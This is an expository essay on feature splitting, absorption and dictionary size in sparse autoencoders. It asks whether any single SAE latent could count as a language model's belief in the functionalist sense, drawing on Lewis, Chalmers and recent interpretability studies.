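# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the question of which feature is the belief

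## What does it mean to ask which feature is the belief?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It computes many layers of numbers between the text and the prediction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for breaking those numbers into parts that a person can recognise, and researchers call the properties they hope to find this way features. Functionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a belief is whatever internal state plays the role of a belief. Together, SAEs and functionalism suggest that we could find a belief in a model simply by listing its features and identifying the one that plays that role.

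The researcher chooses how many features an SAE has, and in an SAE with more features, several narrower ones often replace one broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. So before anyone can check whether a feature plays the role of a belief, they have to specify what the features are, what that role is, and what would count as a match.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

At any point in a text, each unit in a layer of the model has a numerical value. The ordered list of these values is the layer's activation vector. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with a layer of 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*, so that layer's activation vector is a list of 512 numbers, or equivalently a point in 512-dimensional space.

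Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. This neuron is a poor candidate for the model's belief that a text is in Korean, because it is also active on the other three.

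In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed superposition as an explanation. Suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, which may run across many neurons. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but for any number that overlap. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by letting their directions overlap.

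The smallest interesting case appears in a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Take a layer with two neurons and give it three features, whose directions are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If the features are present with strengths $f_1,f_2,f_3\ge 0$, the activation vector is $h=f_1w_1+f_2w_2+f_3w_3$. We read a feature back by taking the inner product of $h$ with that feature's direction (multiplying the matching entries and adding up). Each direction has inner product 1 with itself and $-\tfrac12$ with each of the other two, and this $-\tfrac12$ is the interference.

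If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then $h=(1,0)$ and the three readings are $1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12$. The last two should be zero. Since no feature can have a negative strength, we can correct them by replacing every negative reading with zero. This rule is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is a standard component of neural networks. It gives the correct readings, $1,0,0$.

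Now let features 1 and 2 both be present at strength 1. The vector is $h=(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the readings after the ReLU are $\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0$. These pick out the right two features, but at half their true strength. If all three features are present equally, the arrows cancel and $h=(0,0)$. This is the same vector as when none is present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

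The less often features occur together, the better the scheme works. If each of the three features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the cases with any feature present contain more than one. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks represented more than two, despite the interference.

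Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other can each sit at 45 degrees to two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features do not interfere with each other.

In the toy case, strengths of $1,1,0$ and strengths of $2,2,1$ give the same activation vector, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Even someone who knows all three directions therefore needs a further principle to decide which features are present.

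### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy case, somebody picked the directions in advance. Nobody has a list of directions for a trained language model, and an SAE is a small network that estimates one. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, collect activation vectors from one place in it (Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion), and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few active items in a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of an SAE in a form that covers most versions.

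The encoder comes first. It turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into a list of $m$ activities:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Each of the $m$ places in this list belongs to one latent. The encoder compares $x$ with a pattern for that latent, adds an offset that works as a threshold, and sets anything negative to zero. A latent is active on $x$ if its number comes out above zero. (Some SAEs use a different function in place of the ReLU.)

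The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and each active latent adds its direction in proportion to its activity. A latent therefore consists of a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

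The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The researcher sets $\lambda$, and a higher value makes the descriptions sparser but the reconstruction worse. Bricken and colleagues used a penalty of this form; other designs cap the number of active latents.

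The penalty provides a way to choose between descriptions, which the toy case lacked. The strengths $1,1,0$ and $2,2,1$ rebuild the vector equally well, but their penalties are $2\lambda$ and $5\lambda$, so the first has the lower loss. Choosing the description with the smaller penalty is reasonable if the model's features really are rare, but this is the researcher's assumption and doesn't follow from the vector itself.

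The researcher also chooses the dictionary size $m$ before training starts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents for the same 512 neurons. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) describes a much larger SAE for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, of which about 100 are active at a time. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and advise researchers to try several and keep whichever suits the task. This is sensible for engineering, but it poses a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model believes, because that presumably does not depend on the researcher's task.

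Bricken and colleagues used a simple encoder, rather than a much stronger method for recovering sparse descriptions, partly because a stronger method might recover features that are in some sense present in the activation vector but that the model itself cannot access. This matters for beliefs because a belief has to affect what the model does, and information that no later layer can extract has no effect. An SAE's encoder resembles the model's own layers, so the model can plausibly extract what the encoder can, although this does not show that the model uses any particular latent.

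A feature is a property that the model is thought to represent, such as a text being in Korean, while a latent is one item in an SAE's dictionary, proposed as a feature. Shi and colleagues call the SAE's items "latents" because the method is meant to establish that they are the model's features, so this can't be assumed. They also stress that researchers choose the dictionary size, while the number of features in the model is unknown. A latent can also look convincing even when training has discovered little. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

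Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define, and they worked with three candidate definitions without committing to any. This mattered little in their toy networks, because they had put the features in by hand and could check the results. For a real language model, Bricken and colleagues left open whether the model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They saw some evidence for the first option, because similar features appeared in different models.

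### The belief role and its occupant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) introduces functionalism by comparing mental states to hard drives. A hard drive may be plastic or steel, and it may store data magnetically or with lasers, but it is a hard drive because of how it interacts with the rest of the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the general doctrine that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. The state can consist of anything that can have those relations, so functionalists can take the idea of a believing machine seriously.

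People have many common-sense views about what causes beliefs and what beliefs cause. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Someone who believes *Q* and that *Q* implies *P* typically comes to believe *P*. Someone who wants something and believes that an action would bring it about typically comes to intend that action. People tend to assert what they believe when they have no reason to hide it. This pattern of causes and effects is the belief role, and the internal state that fills it in a given system is its occupant.

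The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a method for defining terms. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) illustrates it with a detective in a country house who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, then tells a long story about what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they understand that X is whoever did the things the story ascribes to X, and likewise for Y and Z. If it turns out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively did those things, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, and the listeners have nothing further to decide.

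Lewis proposed to treat common-sense psychology as a story of this kind. He would collect the platitudes about how mental states interact with stimuli, behaviour and each other, and replace each mental word with a variable. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who introduced the technique. It contains no mental words, and it is true if there are states that stand in all these relations.

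Here is a toy version for one belief, that the museum is closed on Mondays, in a system that plans trips. There is a state $x$, and there is a state $y$, such that

1. reading a reliable notice that the museum closes on Mondays tends to cause $x$;
2. $x$ and $y$ together tend to cause the system to plan the museum visit for a day other than Monday;
3. $x$ tends to cause the system to answer "no" when someone asks whether the museum is open on Mondays and there is no reason to mislead.

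The belief that the museum is closed on Mondays is then the $x$ of which all this is true, and $y$ is the desire to visit the museum. Defining belief and desire together lets functionalists avoid a problem that defeated earlier attempts to define belief by behaviour alone, which is that a belief about closing days leads to no particular plan in someone who does not care about museums. A serious definition would have many more clauses, including some that pin down $y$ separately. It would also have to allow for some false platitudes. Lewis required only that most of them be true, so that one mistake would not imply that there are no beliefs, but he did require that exactly one state occupy the role.

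Given such a definition, finding the belief becomes a matter of deduction. Lewis had drawn the contrast behind it in *Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966): a term for an experience picks out a state by its causal role, while a neural term describes the same state in detail. His argument runs as follows, with $R$ for the role:

- mental state $M$ is the occupant of $R$, by the meaning of the word for $M$;
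- neural state $N$ is the occupant of $R$, as physiology shows;
- therefore $M$ is $N$.

Anyone who says "that feature is the belief" needs this same argument, with interpretability research in place of physiology and a feature in place of $N$. The first premise comes from philosophy, but the second would have to come from experiments, and it is only as reliable as the description of the model in which the candidate feature appears.

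Two refinements affect how literally to take the word "is". First, some functionalists identify a mental state with whatever fills its role, as Lewis did here, while role functionalists identify it with the higher-level property of having some state that fills the role. A role functionalist would not say that a feature *is* the belief, but can still ask which feature fills the role, so the search is much the same. Second, Lewis noted in a footnote that there are as many possible beliefs as there are propositions, and he did not want a separate theoretical term for each. He preferred to speak of a single state of belief that relates a person to propositions, much as temperature relates an object to numbers. The museum definition is easier to follow because it treats one belief as if it had its own role, but this builds in the hope that a single belief will match a single internal item.

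### Having a belief, locating it, and saying what it is about

Someone who asks which feature is the belief may have any of three questions in mind:

- Does the model have the belief?
- Which internal state is the belief?
- What is the belief's content, that is, what does it represent as being so?

It is possible to make good progress on whether a model has beliefs without opening it up. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment would go. For every case they put 16 different prompts to the model. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one number per case, which they read as the model's degree of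 belief, could account for all the answers. (Statisticians call such an inferred number a latent variable. It has nothing to do with the latents of an SAE.)

For the most capable models, a single number per case could account for both the probability answers and the decisions. Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from one and used it to predict the other. In both directions, the predictions ranked cases with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a second number per case brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less coherent, and their answers often shifted with the wording, for instance when the same choice was presented as a bet.

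Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett would say this nearly settles the matter, because they hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief captures the pattern in its behaviour well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on in his head. A functionalist of Lewis's kind also requires that some state fill the belief's role, as the Ramsey sentence claims. Coherent behaviour is decent evidence for that claim, but it does not identify the state. Smolin and Wilder do not try to resolve whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and they offer their method as a way to specify the behaviour whose mechanism others might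 look for.

Sometimes the state is easy to find. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with a memory of plain English sentences, which it consults when deciding what to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that Lewis's functionalism more or less directly counts such agents as having beliefs and desires, because their designers built the stored sentences to work the way the platitudes require. Anyone can find out which state is the agent's belief about the museum by reading the memory file. A language model on its own has no such file. It has weights fixed by training and activation vectors that change with every word.

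Philosophers distinguish beliefs that a person holds even when asleep from judgments that are active at a given moment. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, where standing beliefs would be in the weights and active judgments in the activations. An SAE of the kind described above analyses activation vectors, so its latents are candidates for active judgments at best. There is still something to find in the activations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which stretch of reasoning came before. The weights were the same throughout, so that half must come from what the model had written and the resulting activations.

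A state's content is distinct from the kind of state it is. Fearing that there will be a war and wanting there to be one are different kinds of state with the same content, while believing that it will rain and believing that it will snow are the same kind of state with different contents. According to Chalmers, most theories of how an internal state gets its content appeal to information (what the state correlates with), use (what the state brings about), or both. A unit that is active when cats are around carries information about cats, and if strengthening it makes the system talk about cats, its use also suggests that it represents cats. But these tests can be consistent with several contents. A state that is active whenever the model reads about the museum's Monday closing might represent that the museum closes on Mondays, or that public buildings tend to close at the start of the week.

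Many philosophers also think that a belief's content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so two internally identical systems could have beliefs about different things. If that is right, someone could know which state fills the role and still not know what the belief is about.

Dictionary size causes the most trouble for the question of which state is the belief. Whether a model's answers form a coherent pattern doesn't depend on how anyone describes the activations behind them. But searching for the state that is the belief requires a list of candidates, and an SAE gives a different list at every dictionary size. In a small dictionary, the best candidate for the museum belief might be one latent that is active whenever a text mentions a closed building. A much larger dictionary might describe the same activation vectors with separate latents for closed museums, closed shops and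 closed offices, or for closures on Mondays and closures on holidays.

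## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe feature splitting, and their clearest example concerns base64, a code that writes any data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They compared three dictionaries for the same layer of the same small model. The dictionary of 512 latents had one latent specific to base64, the one of 4,096 had three, and the one of 16,384 had many more.

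### One base64 latent becomes three

The single base64 latent seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.) The three latents that replaced it together covered roughly the same strings. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two also affected the model's predictions slightly differently. Both made further base64 more likely, but the digit latent increased the likelihood of another digit much less. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to how software splits text into tokens. Two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so a token with only one digit is a sign that the next character is not a digit.

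The third latent followed no obvious rule, but it responded particularly strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces in a row. This suggested that the latent picks out base64 strings that encode text in ASCII, a standard code for English characters. To check, the researchers decoded the strings on which each latent was most active. The third latent's strings contained stretches that decoded to text, while those for the letter and digit latents did not.

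Nobody was looking for this distinction, which is some evidence that it comes from the model and not from the researchers' expectations. Finer latents can also differ in their effects. In the dictionary of 512, one latent was active on the word "the" in mathematical writing and made general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The dictionary of 16,384 had a version for machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Functionalists identify a state partly by its effects, so the finer latents are plausible candidates for the real unit. But the broad latent's effects also fitted its own description, so this comparison doesn't settle which is the real unit.

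Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would recover. Similar true features would have similar directions, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster of them with one more general latent. If so, a small dictionary would summarize a large one, and anyone looking for a belief could start with the small dictionary and use larger ones for detail.

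Bricken and colleagues found that latents both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next. A narrow latent can therefore have several broad predecessors, rather than the single one it would have if larger dictionaries only subdivided latents.

Other splits are hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in which a dictionary split a binary property of a sentence, related to the position of its names, across at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have separate roles in the model. They also point out that splitting can lower the training loss even when the data contain no finer features.

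### Narrower latents and new ones

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on activation vectors from halfway through a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In one example, the smallest dictionary has a single latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. The latents in the larger dictionaries have directions close to the original one and stand for more specific things. The largest dictionary also has separate latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge.

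The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes in the same neighbourhood of directions. The smallest dictionary had nothing like them there, and even its nearest latents seemed unrelated. So the earthquake latents, unlike the San Francisco latents, are not finer versions of a latent in the smallest dictionary.

These two kinds of growth cause different problems for someone looking for a belief. If a small dictionary has one latent for San Francisco where a larger one has eleven, that latent is still a candidate for a belief about the city, though perhaps a coarse one. If the small dictionary has no latent for earthquakes, it may contain no candidate for a belief about them, and a researcher who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the model had no such belief.

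Even a dictionary of 34 million latents had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They gave the model each borough's name and looked at the five most active latents on the last token. A language model described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically indicated the borough. This check could miss a borough latent that was active but not among the top five. Still, the researchers concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had found.

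They then examined which concepts get a latent, using between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Concepts that are common in the training text usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, but larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counts as dead if it is never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left roughly 12 million live ones. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

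This fits poorly with the idea that each belief has its own latent. How often people write about a London borough is not part of the belief role, because someone can read once that a borough lies south of the Thames and firmly believe it.

But information can be present without a dedicated latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of a dictionary with no latent for New York City but with latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together would specify the city. The missing boroughs may likewise be represented by combinations of other latents, in which case the dictionary would contain all the information but have no single latent for any of them. They may also be in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This part could hold up to 35% of the variance, since all three dictionaries accounted for at least 65%. Counting latents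 cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Absorption

In the base64 and San Francisco cases, narrower latents replaced a broad one. A larger dictionary can also keep the broad latent but leave it inactive on a few of its cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using a deliberately simple task, naming the first letter of a word. Spelling gives the right answer for every word, so researchers can check whether a latent is active everywhere it should be.

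Chanin and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and a public collection of SAEs for it with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, trained at different layers and levels of sparsity. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. As a reference, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property from the activation vector, and it yields a direction for that property.

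For each letter, one or two latents usually were an obvious match for the probe's direction, but no dictionary's latents classified words as well as the probes did. In very sparse dictionaries, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. They missed fewer words in less sparse dictionaries but were more often active on the wrong ones.

In one dictionary, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that were on words starting with S) and recall (the share of words starting with S that activated it), was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

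Chanin and colleagues checked whether this narrower latent was also adding information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on this word as the main latent usually is, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the rebuilt vector as the main latent usually does.

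To test causation, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" latent was supplying the information that the word starts with S, and the general latent was not involved. A sparsity penalty encourages this because the penalty is smaller for one active latent than for two.

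To measure how common absorption is, they followed the same procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latent that best picks out words beginning with that letter. Add further latents to make a group only if each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every latent in the group is inactive.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's answer depends on each latent.
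4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, including those they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Mean rates reached about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues, and were higher for larger and sparser dictionaries. Making the dictionary smaller or less sparse therefore reduces absorption, but Chanin and colleagues concluded that neither change is enough to remove it.

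Step 1 allows for groups because some splits are harmless. One dictionary had two latents for words beginning with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Anyone who knows about both can combine them to detect an initial L. With absorption, the exceptions follow no such rule, and someone who looked only at the strongest examples of the "starts with S" latent would not suspect that any exist.

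The measured rates could be too low or too high. Chanin and colleagues think they are probably too low, because their procedure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the general latent is only weakened. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found both patterns when they inspected examples by hand for *SAEBench*, a set of tests they ran on more than 200 SAEs, and they extended the measure to include both. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues point out that the original procedure depends on three thresholds set by hand, with no estimate of how many false positives they let through. The procedure also compares latents with a probe, which may not match a unit the model uses. All the evidence from trained models concerns first letters, in the layers before the model moves the spelling information to the end of the prompt.

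Absorption matters for beliefs because it makes an inactive latent poor evidence that the model has not made the corresponding judgment. Suppose that a latent for closed buildings is active in most of the relevant texts but not for one famous museum, which has its own latent. The model may still plan correctly around that museum's closing day, using part of the direction of a latent that seems to be about the museum instead of the general latent.

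Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. This often worked in the best dictionaries, but the effect varied widely around the average, with the answer changing completely for some words and not at all for others. It worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, so the smaller dictionary had the better candidates on this causal test, although the larger one made finer distinctions.

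### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues set out to test whether SAEs meet the conditions that Bricken and colleagues' idea of true features requires. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If a model had canonical units and an SAE found them, everyone looking for a belief would at least start from the same list of candidates.

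Their test of completeness, SAE stitching, compares dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents between them. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, which double in size from 768 latents to 98,304, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. Since an SAE's output is a sum over its latents, it is easy to add one more. Leaving aside a small adjustment for the constant offsets, adding latent $j$ from the larger dictionary to the smaller one gives

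$$\hat x_{\text{new}}=\hat x_{\text{small}}+f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the latent's activity and $d_j$ its direction. If the average reconstruction error falls, the latent has supplied something that the small dictionary lacked. Leask and colleagues call this a novel latent. If the error rises, the small dictionary already had the information, and the sum now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent. A San Francisco latent with a close match in the small dictionary would behave in this second way, because adding it would overshoot.

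Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at which latents tended to reduce the error.

Comparing the dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents this way gave 657 novel latents, or 43% of the larger dictionary. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The full larger dictionary has an error about 18% lower than the smaller one, so on this rough measure, roughly half of the improvement comes from information that the smaller dictionary had missed.

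One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary has no latent for the phrase, and it does especially badly on text where the novel latent is active. On that text, its error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Reconstruction latents cannot simply be added to the smaller dictionary, so Leask and colleagues grouped similar latents from the two dictionaries and, within each group, replaced the smaller dictionary's latents with the larger one's. This almost always reduced the number of active latents, because the larger dictionary represents similar information more sparsely. By adding novel latents and then exchanging the rest, they could move step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

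This is the best evidence so far that a growing dictionary both divides old information more finely and captures information that it previously missed. The boundary between the two isn't sharp because, as Shi and colleagues observe, similarity varies continuously and the threshold is a choice. The two models also needed different thresholds, so 0.7 has no special meaning. However, as a control, Leask and colleagues trained two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of the latents in one had a match above 0.7 in the other, which suggests that the novel latents aren't just products of chance in training.

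Stitching shows that the smaller dictionary in each comparison is incomplete, but it can't show that the larger one is complete. There is no sign that the largest GPT-2 dictionary was complete, since its error was still about 6% lower than that of the dictionary half its size.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

While stitching, Leask and colleagues noticed that some latents in a larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one. To illustrate how this might happen, they describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would need only one. The nine describe the coloured shapes more sparsely but contain no information that the six lack. Yet they change which latent would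 be the judgment that something is blue, because the small dictionary has one latent for blue and the large one has three that each combine blue with a shape.

To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. About four meta-latents were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

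The meta-SAE accounted for 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions. Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent could be identified from its meta-latents. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly selected latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such a dictionary, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. This suggests that latents in large dictionaries are partly built from those in small ones.

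These results count against the idea that larger dictionaries approach indivisible features. The eleven San Francisco latents are finer than the single one because each applies to fewer cases. But a concept that applies to fewer cases often combines more properties, as "blue square" does compared with "blue". So as a dictionary's latents become narrower, they may also become more complex.

It is less clear how strongly the results count against indivisibility in the model itself. The meta-SAE leaves nearly half of the variance in the directions unexplained, and some of the parts it finds look more like associations than components. For instance, the latent for the Android operating system includes a meta-latent for Californian cities, though being Californian is not part of being Android. Shi and colleagues object that reconstructing the directions does not test when the parts are active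 or what happens when someone intervenes on them. The model might use the Einstein direction as a single unit even though it is similar to several others. The meta-SAE is also an SAE whose size somebody chose, so a different size might well give different parts.

Leask and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. They studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their methods do not identify canonical units or determine the right dictionary size for a given task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, since a model might store some things in another form, as with a group of GPT-2 latents for weekdays that together trace a circle. Leask and colleagues also tested how well the single best latent in each GPT-2 dictionary could classify text in eight datasets, for example by language or by whether a review was favourable. The effect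 of dictionary size varied by dataset. So someone who chose the latent that best tracked each belief could end up using different dictionaries of the same model for different beliefs.

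## Why do features split, and does the splitting end?

The two main explanations of feature splitting disagree about which latents correspond to anything in the model. On the fine-grained reading, the narrowest latents come closest to the model's own features, and a small dictionary merges several of those features into one latent. On the compound reading, the model's features are simple parts, and the narrow latents are combinations of those parts that appear because of how researchers train SAEs.

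### The fine-grained reading and the compound reading

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the true features are fine-grained. On this view, "the" in abstract algebra and "the" in machine learning are two separate features of the model.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, used the same latents to argue for the compound reading. Suppose the model has separate features for the word "the", for mathematical prose, for topology and for abstract algebra. A small dictionary has room only for common combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose. A larger one can add rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology. So the latents become narrower as the dictionary grows, and they point in similar directions because they all include the direction for "the".

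Both readings therefore predict narrower latents in tight clusters, so observing these doesn't help us choose between them. The choice matters for the museum belief. Suppose a huge dictionary has a latent for museums closing on Mondays. On the fine-grained reading, this latent is a better candidate for the belief than a broad latent for closed buildings. On the compound reading, it may just combine the model's features for museums, closing and Mondays, in which case the model might have no single unit for the belief.

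Till also argued that compounds can keep an SAE from learning rare features. If a model has two common features that often occur together and one rare feature, an SAE with three latents may use one for each common feature and the third for their combination, and so miss the rare feature. A fourth latent may not help, because if the common features occur together in varying proportions, the SAE may use it for the same combination in a different proportion. This could be one reason even large dictionaries lack latents for rare concepts, though it is hard to check in a model whose features nobody knows.

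### How a compound lowers the penalty

A small example shows why training favours compounds. Suppose a model uses the direction $(1,0)$ to represent dogs and $(0,1)$ to represent whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs. A text about a poodle gives the activation vector $(1,0)$. A text about a labrador gives $(1,1)$, because a labrador is also a dog.

A dictionary that matches the true features has one latent for each direction. Both latents must be active at strength 1 to reconstruct $(1,1)$, so their total activity is 2 and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

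Now keep the dog latent but replace the other one with a compound that points along the diagonal:

$$c=\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad (1,1)=\sqrt2\,c.$$

This direction also has length 1. The compound can reconstruct the labrador vector on its own with an activity of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries have two latents, reconstruct the inputs perfectly, and give the poodle a penalty of $\lambda$. The dictionary with the compound therefore has the lower loss, however rare labradors are.

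Bricken and colleagues require directions of length 1 because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by making every direction longer and every activity smaller.

An ordinary encoder can produce these activities. For a vector $(x_1,x_2)$, the dog latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and the compound computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,x_2)$. The dog latent is therefore inactive on a labrador, even though by assumption the model represents every labrador as a dog. This is absorption, the pattern that Chanin and colleagues found in their first-letter experiment. If the dictionary also gains a compound for every other breed, the dog latent no longer activates on any dog and has split completely.

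Compounds can also reduce the penalty when neither property implies the other. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, one compound latent replaces two simple ones. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the total activity again falls from 2 to 1.41. With $n$ perpendicular parts of equal strength, it falls from $n$ to $\sqrt n$, so combining four parts halves the penalty.

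The drawback is that compounds need more latents. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes need 200 simple latents but 10,000 compounds. A small dictionary can't fit them all, but a larger one can fit more, and the loss does not count the size of the dictionary. (Some researchers propose to measure the length of the whole description instead.)

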